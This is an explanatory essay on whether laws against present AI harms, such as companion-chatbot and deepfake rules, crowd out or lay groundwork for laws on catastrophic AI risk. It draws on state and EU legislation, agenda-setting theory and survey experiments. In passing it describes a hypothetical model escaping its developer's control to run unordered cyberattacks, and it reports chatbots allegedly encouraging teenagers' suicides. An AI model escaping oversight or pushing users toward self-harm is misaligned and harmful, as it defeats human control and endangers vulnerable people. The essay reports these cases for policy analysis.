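# Does regulating present AI harms crowd out the governance of catastrophic AI risks?

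## What does it mean for present AI harms to crowd out catastrophic risks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the law that governs how companies build AI systems and how people and organisations use them. Legislators have had two broad reasons for writing it: AI systems already injure people, and many researchers fear that far more capable systems could cause a disaster. People who work on AI policy disagree about how these reasons interact. Laws that address present injuries might use up the attention and political will needed to protect against disaster, but they might also make that protection easier to build.

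### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are injuries that AI systems already cause to identifiable victims. In the Netherlands, the tax administration relied on risk profiles from AI systems and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, then pushed them into poverty by demanding large sums back (Brauner and Chan, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). Another example is sexual deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos that show a real person in a sexual scene that never took place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes such abuse as well documented, though systematic data on how common it is remain scarce.

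Catastrophic risk is the chance that highly capable AI will cause mass casualties, vast damage or loss of human control. For example, a model might give a terrorist group expert help in making a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control and carry out cyberattacks that nobody ordered. Both possibilities appear in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of this sort will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property (AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York now uses the same definition, according to a briefing by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

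The two categories differ in more than size. The Dutch affair hurt far more than 50 people, but the harm came from thousands of separate decisions, none of which involved the kind of model California's legislators had in mind. Cyberattacks can fall into either category. Criminals who use AI to steal a hospital's records cause a present harm. If an AI system carried out an attack by itself and cut off a region's power for weeks, the attack might well meet California's threshold.

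### Rules for models and rules for uses

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions, whereas older systems mostly did one job each. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because capability is hard to measure, legislators usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Frontier rules are duties like these, which legislators place on developers of frontier models because of what those models might do.

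Use-based rules depend on what somebody does with an AI system, however capable it is. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), gives the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked women down because the company's past hires were mostly men. A use-based rule on hiring would apply equally to that program and to an employer who asked the newest chatbot to sort the same résumés. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the contrast as one between "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools, and "developers" such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. American states were working on both kinds of rule in late 2025. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) found some considering frontier bills and others considering bills on mental health treatment, automated decisions and companion chatbots,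 which are designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user.

Harm-driven regulation means rules that legislators adopt in response to present harms. These rules are often use-based, but they need not be. A legislature alarmed by abusive chatbot replies could require developers to have outsiders attack every large model before release and record what goes wrong. Tokson and colleagues point out that the same tests would help show how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it holds.

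### Why slow progress creates the problem

AI has improved in steps, which leaves time for smaller incidents and for laws about them. If it had jumped from harmless to catastrophic within a month, there would have been no such laws to compete with the governance of catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues report that over 2025, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from ones that take a person under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour (an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision). Companies sell the systems built at each step, and with enough users even a rare fault will regularly hurt people. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more, so a fault that hurt one in a million of them each week would hurt at least 700 people.

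Legislators therefore hear regularly from victims of present harms, while much of the evidence on catastrophe consists of laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

One large accident might be enough to make governments act on catastrophic AI risks. People in AI governance call such an event a warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the conditions for one to move governments, including that the event is sudden, surprises people and is blamed on AI. Gradual change makes surprise less likely. Drones that delivered tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and few people who have already read about several AI-assisted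 cyberattacks will be surprised by another. A pandemic would be shocking enough, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to cause it, just as they have not resolved the origin of COVID-19. The essay rates each scenario by judgement, without data, and its writers want an immediate halt to frontier AI development. They also concede that many smaller steps might add up to effective governance without a single shock, in which case lesser incidents would matter more than the rest of their argument implies.

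Laws also become outdated while legislators write them, because models improve from month to month and major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A law about chatbots that answer questions may come into force when the same companies are selling agents that book flights and move money. Rules for frontier models have the same problem. Developers have learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers, and a threshold that counts only training compute will miss that improvement. California's legislators made some provision for this. According to AGORA's text, a state department must advise them every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, though they don't have to follow the advice.

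### Two claims about what would otherwise have happened

Crowding out means that harm-driven regulation makes the governance of catastrophic risk weaker or later than it would otherwise have been. If it makes that governance stronger or earlier, this is the groundwork effect.

To judge whether rules on present harms crowd out the governance of catastrophic risks, we should compare our world with one that has the same technology and the same incidents, but in which legislators did not pass those rules. Removing the incidents as well would mix their effects with those of the rules. For example, a chatbot scandal might help a frontier bill by alarming voters about AI in general, even while the chatbot law that follows takes up committee time the bill needed. The rules could also affect the timing and strength of frontier laws differently. Legislators might pass a frontier law two years sooner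 because they could copy it from a chatbot law, but the law might be weak because it was copied.

Both claims are about cause and effect, so someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely could accept that crowding out happens and not mind.

Counting laws cannot show which of these claims is true, because the same count is consistent with all of them. Suppose a legislature passes twenty laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software, and one on frontier models. If it would have passed three frontier laws without the twenty, then the twenty crowded out two. If it would have passed one anyway, they made no difference. If it would have passed none, they helped bring about the one it passed. The imbalance also arises because present harms are varied and tend to get a statute each, whereas few companies train frontier models and one statute can cover them all.

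Tokson and colleagues made the groundwork claim most clearly. They argued that once a first AI law exists, legislators can respond to new dangers by amending it, which is easier than starting from nothing. They added that a political culture that recognises one AI risk will more readily recognise the next, and they saw little reason to expect work on one risk to get in the way of work on another. They were reasoning about how politics should unfold, and when they wrote in April 2024 there were few AI laws to check that reasoning against. Their best examples are also broad measures, such as government screening of models before release. A criminal ban on sexual deepfakes gives no regulator that power, so the argument may hold for some harm-driven laws and fail for others. The case for crowding out starts from the limits on legislators' time and on the number of regulatory staff who understand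 the technology.

### The complaint of 2023

In 2023 the better-known complaint was the reverse, that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many academics. Dylan Baker,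 an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. A June editorial in *Nature*, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that doomsday talk also helps technology firms by weakening the case for regulating them. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged regulators not to be misled by such talk in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had already called it crucial to address harms that people were suffering now. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to collect the signatures, responded to the critics in TIME in August. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have the same roots,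 since engineers cannot reliably make AI systems behave as intended and competition rewards companies that skip safety checks. Replying to *Nature* in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention, and that it would be a mistake to neglect either kind of risk for the other.

That complaint needs the same test as the opposite one, which is whether legislators would have done more about biased software or deepfakes if fewer people had talked about extinction. The participants argued from what seemed plausible to them and measured nothing. A year later, in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) blamed the quarrel itself. Dozens of AI bills had stalled in Congress, and industry lobbyists who opposed both camps were gaining ground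 while the camps attacked each other. If Arnold and Toner were right, both kinds of law can be weak for the same reason, so the absence of a frontier law doesn't prove that another AI law displaced it.

### Where an effect could show

Regulating present harms could crowd out the governance of catastrophic risks, or lay the groundwork for it, through five channels: public concern, legislative time, the form of the law, political backing and the work of agencies. A single law could have opposite effects through different channels. For example, a chatbot law could help by making voters warier of AI, but hinder by taking up the time of the only committee able to hear a frontier bill.

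Public concern comes first in the chain. People may have a limited capacity for worry, so that alarm about teenagers and chatbots leaves less for engineered pandemics, or one worry may increase the other. According to the summary in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, experiments by the researchers Hoes and Gilardi found that stories of existential risk did not lower concern about immediate harms. That result bears more on the 2023 complaint that existential risk distracts from present harms than on the reverse claim that present harms distract from catastrophic risks.

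Time is the most obvious constraint. Many American state legislatures meet for only part of the year, and a bill that gets no hearing dies. But members and staff who have worked on a deepfake bill know more about AI when they take up a harder bill.

The form of a law matters because its definitions outlast the incident that prompted them. A law written around a particular product or use may not cover more capable systems. The EU AI Act was built around uses, for example, and its drafters had to add general-purpose models. But later legislators can reuse a well-drafted definition or reporting duty.

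Regulating present harms can affect political support for governing catastrophic risks in several ways. Parents and victims' groups who win a chatbot law may be satisfied and stop campaigning, or they may go on to support rules for frontier AI. Companies may accept a chatbot law in exchange for the defeat of frontier rules. Heavy-handed rules on everyday uses of AI could also turn businesses and voters against all AI regulation.

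Crowding out affects agencies last, when they have to carry out the laws. Arnold and Toner observed in 2024 that even the lead federal agencies on AI were typically short of money and of staff who understood the technology. An official who gains experience by investigating biased lending software might later be the person best able to question a frontier developer, or might be too busy with lending cases to do so.

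## Why do visible incidents produce laws, and how does one law affect the next?

Legislators never have time for all the problems that officials, campaigners and researchers bring to them. Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for the process that determines which problems legislators take up. They developed much of the theory by studying oil spills, toxic waste and other dangers that frightened the public before AI did. It helps to explain why AI laws so often follow a scandal. Some of the closest evidence on how one law affects the next comes from experiments on climate policy.

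### How a problem gets onto the agenda

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes public attention to a problem as a five-stage cycle. At first only specialists worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. They gradually realise what they would have to give up for one, lose interest, and in the last stage leave the problem to whatever agencies and programmes governments set up at the height of the alarm. Those agencies usually survive, so even a short period of voters demanding action can have lasting effects on government.

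A law requires more than alarm. The political scientist John Kingdon, in a 1984 book that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise, divided policymaking into three "streams": the problems that people notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A "policy window" opens when all three favour the same change. Most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem before officials can design a solution. A proposal is much more likely to become law if somebody drafted it before the event that made it popular.

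Kingdon thought problems often needed a push to get policymakers' attention, such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares such "focusing events" across earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed oil-spill legislation that had been stuck for fourteen years. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less definite results, because its effects were hard to see and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. By this comparison, a laboratory finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen would probably move legislators less than one teenager's death, even if the danger it revealed were far larger.

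Birkland (2018) later argued that researchers had kept only part of Kingdon's idea, the sudden event that "bowls over everything on the agenda". Kingdon also included symbols and personal experiences, and this wider version fits AI better. Families' lawsuits brought deaths linked to chatbots to public attention one at a time, months after they happened, rather than through a single disaster that shocked a whole country overnight.

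Worry also has to spread from a few people to many. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the finding that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. People who know little about a risk also go by what others seem to believe, and some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each public expression of alarm makes further alarm more likely. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an "availability cascade" and use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start one, whether their motives are selfish or generous.

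Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began taking a petition door to door, and she later appeared on national television. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion for waste sites over five years. The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting such a law before Love Canal became national news, as Kingdon's account would predict, but Kuran and Sunstein judge that the publicity was crucial to getting it passed. Follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Even so, in 1987 Americans ranked hazardous waste sites above every other environmental problem, including the thinning of the ozone layer, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning them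 up.

Kuran and Sunstein chose Love Canal because they think the alarm was mistaken. It would be unfair to say the same of the alarm over the chatbot deaths or sexual deepfakes, but Love Canal still shows how long one well-publicised harm can dominate public priorities.

Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, see bursts of policy change as a regular part of American policymaking. Most of the time, pressure for change provokes resistance, and policy stays roughly where it was. Occasionally, though, one change encourages more. When politicians talk about an issue, voters worry about it more, and politicians respond to that worry. A change in one place also makes a change in the next more likely.

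### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. It was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The case drew national coverage, including ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*.

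New York acted first. On 8 May 2025, its legislators passed a state budget that also required companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to refer suicidal users to crisis services (WSKG, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers*, 2025). The budget was already five weeks late and had to pass, so the chatbot rules did not need a separate bill. The rules took effect on 5 November.

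*First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, recounts the more ordinary route that California's SB 243 took to become law. Padilla held a press conference with Garcia early in 2025, and Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. In August the public learned of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, allegedly with encouragement from ChatGPT. Padilla wrote about the case to every member of the legislature. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate passed it by 33 to 3 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, almost exactly a year after Garcia filed suit.

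This is the sponsor's own account, and sponsors like to connect their bills to sympathetic victims. The dates do support the connection. Setzer's death helped put the bill on the agenda. Raine's became public when the bill was well advanced, so it could have helped only in the final votes.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), but by July another fourteen states had enacted companion-chatbot or similar laws. Eight of these states were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) found that most of these laws built on the two from 2025. The deaths were one reason for the new laws. Another was President Trump's December 2025 executive order against "onerous" state AI laws,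 which made an exception for child safety and so left chatbots among the safer subjects for a state to regulate. Babwah Brennen thinks chatbots would have attracted attention anyway.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a second set of California laws, which included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Maria Raine, Adam's mother, attended an event for the laws that day with a photograph of her son, which appears in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Nearly two years had passed since Garcia's lawsuit, long enough for public attention to have declined as Downs's cycle describes. The gradual spread of AI may have prevented that decline, since each new case can revive attention before it fades.

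### Grok and the European ban

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and in some cases of children. The European Commission had proposed amendments to the EU AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and postpone some of its deadlines. Legislators added a ban on AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, about seven months after the scandal, and the ban applies from 2 December. The AI Act itself had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

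The timing suggests that Grok probably helped prompt the ban, but "nudification" apps had been causing outrage for years, and the ban might have come without Grok. National Law Review attributes the ban more broadly to the EU's growing concern about harms that AI makes possible, and notes that other laws already covered such conduct.

The same package postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, from August 2026 to December 2027, but left the rules for the largest general-purpose models on schedule. The Commission had planned the postponement before the scandal, so the ban is very unlikely to have caused it. There is also no sign that the ban weakened the rules for large models.

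### Competition for legislative time

A chatbot bill takes time that legislators could have spent on a frontier AI bill, but it may also lead them to spend more time on AI overall. The net effect on frontier AI legislation depends on how much time it adds.

Suppose a legislature has ten slots a year for AI bills and, without chatbot bills, would give four to frontier bills and six to other AI matters. Now suppose chatbot bills take five slots, and the other bills split the rest in the same proportion as before. If the total stays at ten, frontier bills get two of the remaining five slots, half of what they would have had. But if hearings and votes on chatbots make members and voters more interested in AI, so that the legislature adds two slots for every one spent on chatbots, the total rises to twenty. Fifteen slots then remain after the chatbot bills, and frontier bills get six.

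| New AI slots for each chatbot slot | Total AI slots | Left after chatbot bills | Frontier slots | Change from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 6 | +2 |

Suppose chatbot bills take C slots, each of these brings in g new ones, and frontier bills get a share s of whatever is left. The number of frontier slots then changes by s × C × (g − 1), so there is a groundwork effect only if each chatbot slot brings in more than one new slot. g includes only slots that come from interest created by the work on chatbot bills, because the deaths and lawsuits would have alarmed people anyway.

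The share of slots that goes to frontier bills may also change. If voters care more about children than about AI as such, the new slots may go to further bills on children's use of technology. California's 2026 package also covered social media and school laptops. If fifteen slots were left but the frontier share was 20% instead of 40%, frontier bills would get three slots, one fewer than without any chatbot bills.

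Real legislatures probably fall somewhere between the fixed case and the growing one. By Babwah Brennen's count, the states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 a year earlier. The total did not grow even though chatbot laws multiplied, which fits the fixed case better. But federal pressure on the states also grew over that period, and Babwah Brennen suspects it kept some of them from legislating on AI at all.

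### When one policy seems to be enough

A first law can also weaken demand for a second by making people feel that the problem has been dealt with. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, from the Commons Social Change Library, lists this among the reasons policy windows close in its summary of Kingdon's work. Individuals behave similarly. The psychologist Elke Weber, who studied how farmers respond to climate change, coined the term "single action bias" for people's tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, even when further steps would help.

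Economists have had a related argument about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Critics warned that nudges might displace stronger policies. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) recall the economist Richard Thaler's complaint that the only source cited for this worry was a newspaper opinion piece, which Loewenstein had co-written. They decided to test whether nudges had this effect.

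In the simplest of their experiments, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject a carbon tax of $40 a ton, and 70% accepted it. The other half could also choose a nudge that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. This group could choose both policies, but only 55% supported the tax.

Another experiment more closely resembled one law following another, because it varied the order of the decisions. Support for the tax was 61% when people decided about it first, but 43% when they decided about the nudge first. The drop was almost as large among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on public policy in some way. Their support was 76% with the tax first and 59% with the nudge first.

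Some of the results were weaker. When Hagmann and colleagues repeated the simplest experiment with 800 people, offering a nudge lowered support for the tax by about eight percentage points, whether they described the tax mildly or stressed its costs. Neither drop was statistically significant at the 5% level. A later comparison of the two orders gave a nine-point drop, which also fell just short of significance. Across all the environmental experiments, the effect was clear but fairly small, at 0.30 on a standardised scale. The choices were also hypothetical, and people made them within minutes of each other, whereas legislatures may pass related laws years apart.

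A nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. In an experiment with 802 people, offering the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%. Offering a nudge towards retirement saving made no difference, with support at 44% either way. People who considered the tax first supported the nudge as much as anyone else, so the effect wasn't simply a dislike of choosing two policies. Hagmann and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe in a painless solution. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and 79% still supported the nudge.

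If AI works the same way, whether a chatbot law weakens support for a frontier law depends on whether voters see one problem or two. People who see chatbots as a child safety issue and AI-assisted pandemics as a national security issue should be as unaffected as those who read about retirement saving. People who think of both as "AI safety" might conclude that the chatbot law has solved the problem. This complicates the groundwork argument of Tokson and colleagues, who expected recognition of one AI risk to make the next easier to recognise. Their argument depends on people connecting the two risks, and the same connection can let a small policy displace a large one.

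The carbon tax example probably overstates the danger, however. The tax would raise participants' own bills, and support for it rose to 73% when they learned that its revenue could reduce other taxes. The direct costs of frontier AI rules fall on a handful of companies, so voters have less reason to look for a painless substitute. Legislators whom those companies lobby may be more tempted to accept one.

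California's child-safety campaigners kept campaigning after SB 243. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots in 2025, and its backers turned it into a ballot initiative, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups.

### Building on the first law

Early choices in lawmaking become hard to reverse, because companies, officials and lawyers organise their work around them. Social scientists call this path dependence. The companion-chatbot laws of 2026 took most of their content from California and New York because copying a law that has already passed is easier than designing one. Companies that have paid to comply with these laws will resist a fundamentally different kind of law. If legislators keep copying the same text, they may treat AI as a danger to the person talking to it and neglect dangers to everyone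 else.

Frontier laws, however, also build on one another. New York's governor signed a frontier law, the RAISE Act, only in a version close to California's SB 53, and Illinois then adopted the same template and added outside audits, as Engine reports. California and New York, which began the wave of chatbot laws, both passed frontier laws in 2025 as well. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, lists SB 53 alongside SB 243. New York's rules on AI companions took effect six weeks before the governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. A legislature can evidently pass both kinds of law in one year, though its frontier law might still have been stronger without competition from the chatbot law.

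A first law may help later ones because the people who carry it out learn about the subject. SB 243 requires companies to send California's Department of Public Health yearly figures on how often they referred users to crisis services, so some officials there will learn how chatbot companies detect dangerous conversations. That knowledge would help little in judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The EU's amendments are more promising because, along with the ban, they gave new powers to investigate and inspect companies to the European AI Office, which also supervises the largest general-purpose models.

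New allies are another possible benefit. Garcia and the Raine family had no reason to follow AI policy before their sons died, and legislators of both parties have now voted for an AI law. Success can also spread between governments. *Institutions in the politics of policy change* cites research in which policies in one part of the United States or the EU opened policy windows in another.

Legislators can also add new rules to an old law without replacing it, which political scientists call layering. The EU did this when it added the ban on intimate imagery to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Padilla suggested a similar path for SB 243 when he told the Senate it would become "the bedrock for further regulation". In July 2026 California's legislators were considering a bill to amend the chatbot law to require risk assessments before release, Babwah Brennen reports. Companies that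 had to assess a chatbot for dangers to children before releasing it would at least have staff and procedures for such testing, and a later law could extend the tests to other dangers.

In 2026, Connecticut passed a single law that regulates chatbots and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. But the law does not require those developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents or submit to outside audits.

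## Does worry about one kind of AI harm reduce worry about the other?

Experiments and polls give little sign that worrying about one kind of AI harm makes people worry less about the other. But researchers have mostly tested whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms, which was critics' complaint in 2023. They have hardly tested whether attention to present harms makes people less concerned about extinction.

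### What headlines about extinction do

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

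Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they tested many hypotheses, and some would have appeared true by chance.

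| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
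| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, though only one of the six is clearly different from zero. The seventh, a drop in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed significance. That drop could be a real contrast effect, since a biased hiring program may look minor next to extinction, but the larger June study did not reproduce it. Based on the June p-values, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered any of the three ratings of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

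In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential harm could mean the end of humanity. Someone who rates mass unemployment near the top of the scale has little room to rate extinction higher, so these ratings are probably a poor guide to how people would weigh the two against each other.

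Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, praised the study and said he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he thought the two camps had been benefiting from each other's work since President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

### The record of 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance analyst whose sympathies were closer to the catastrophic-risk camp had already looked for real-world evidence of distraction. The analyst used new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants to check what happened to work on present harms after that spring's warnings about extinction, and also drew a comparison to environmentalism.

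Funding for work on present AI harms continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Emily Bender and other prominent critics of the warnings about extinction gained followers faster during and after those warnings than before. In a statistical model of Google searches that controlled for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other topics showed no clear link.

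Policy was more mixed. Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as more speculative dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said other forums were better suited to present harms. That is a reasonable division of labour, but they would probably have said the same if they had given those harms less priority.

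These data cover only a few months, and foundations can take that long to decide on a grant. The data are consistent with the later experiments, but both concern the same direction of effect.

### What headlines about present harms do

Whether crowding out occurs depends partly on how reading about present harms affects concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help answer this, because the group that read about immediate dangers also rated existential risks. The article plots that group's ratings from June but doesn't estimate how the headlines changed them, since its hypothesis was about distraction from immediate harms. The data are public, so someone else could estimate the effect.

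The effect could depend on which harm people read about first. A person can read about extinction, find it far-fetched and worry about deepfakes as much as before. Stories about deepfakes could make AI in general seem more dangerous, but they could also lead people to think of it as an ordinary consumer product with ordinary faults.

*What concerns people about AI?*, a report by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns, from job losses to superintelligence. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 (1 would be perfect), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation. So people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about the others too. This doesn't rule out a trade-off, because some people may worry more about everything, even if worrying more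 about one harm makes them worry less about another. To find out, we would need to track the same people's concerns over time.

Hoes and Gilardi, by contrast, found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors. The two results are compatible if people see the risks as related but distinct. That would be mildly reassuring about crowding out, because Hagmann and colleagues found in experiments that a nudge weakened support for a tax only when both addressed the same problem.

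Polling over time also gives little support to the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026, a period that included the Setzer and Raine cases and the Grok scandal. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If coverage of present harms used up people's worry, we might have expected this concern to fall. But AI also became far more capable over those years, which could have raised concern enough to hide such an effect.

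### Using present harms to win support

Some campaigners hope to use concern about present harms to build support for governing catastrophic risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and they say openly that they are looking for messages that will do so.

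A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

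However, the ranking only partly follows the divide between present and future harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health, and appealed especially to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People seem to respond more to dangers they can easily picture, such as a weapon, than to extinction, which is harder to picture.

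This method also forces a choice, so a message that moved people can still come last if the others moved them more. Campaigners can therefore use the test to decide which message to lead with, but it doesn't show whether hearing about children makes people care less about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the British summit, then rose in August 2025 with the news about Adam Raine. Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time. The groundwork effect would produce this pattern, but this is one episode, and Trippenbach and colleagues call search data volatile and limited.

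They expect safety testing, audits and whistleblower protections won in response to deaths linked to chatbots to help against catastrophic risks later. They also admit that campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots, or could provoke the industry into portraying AI risk as a moral panic. Their message test provides no evidence about which of these will happen.

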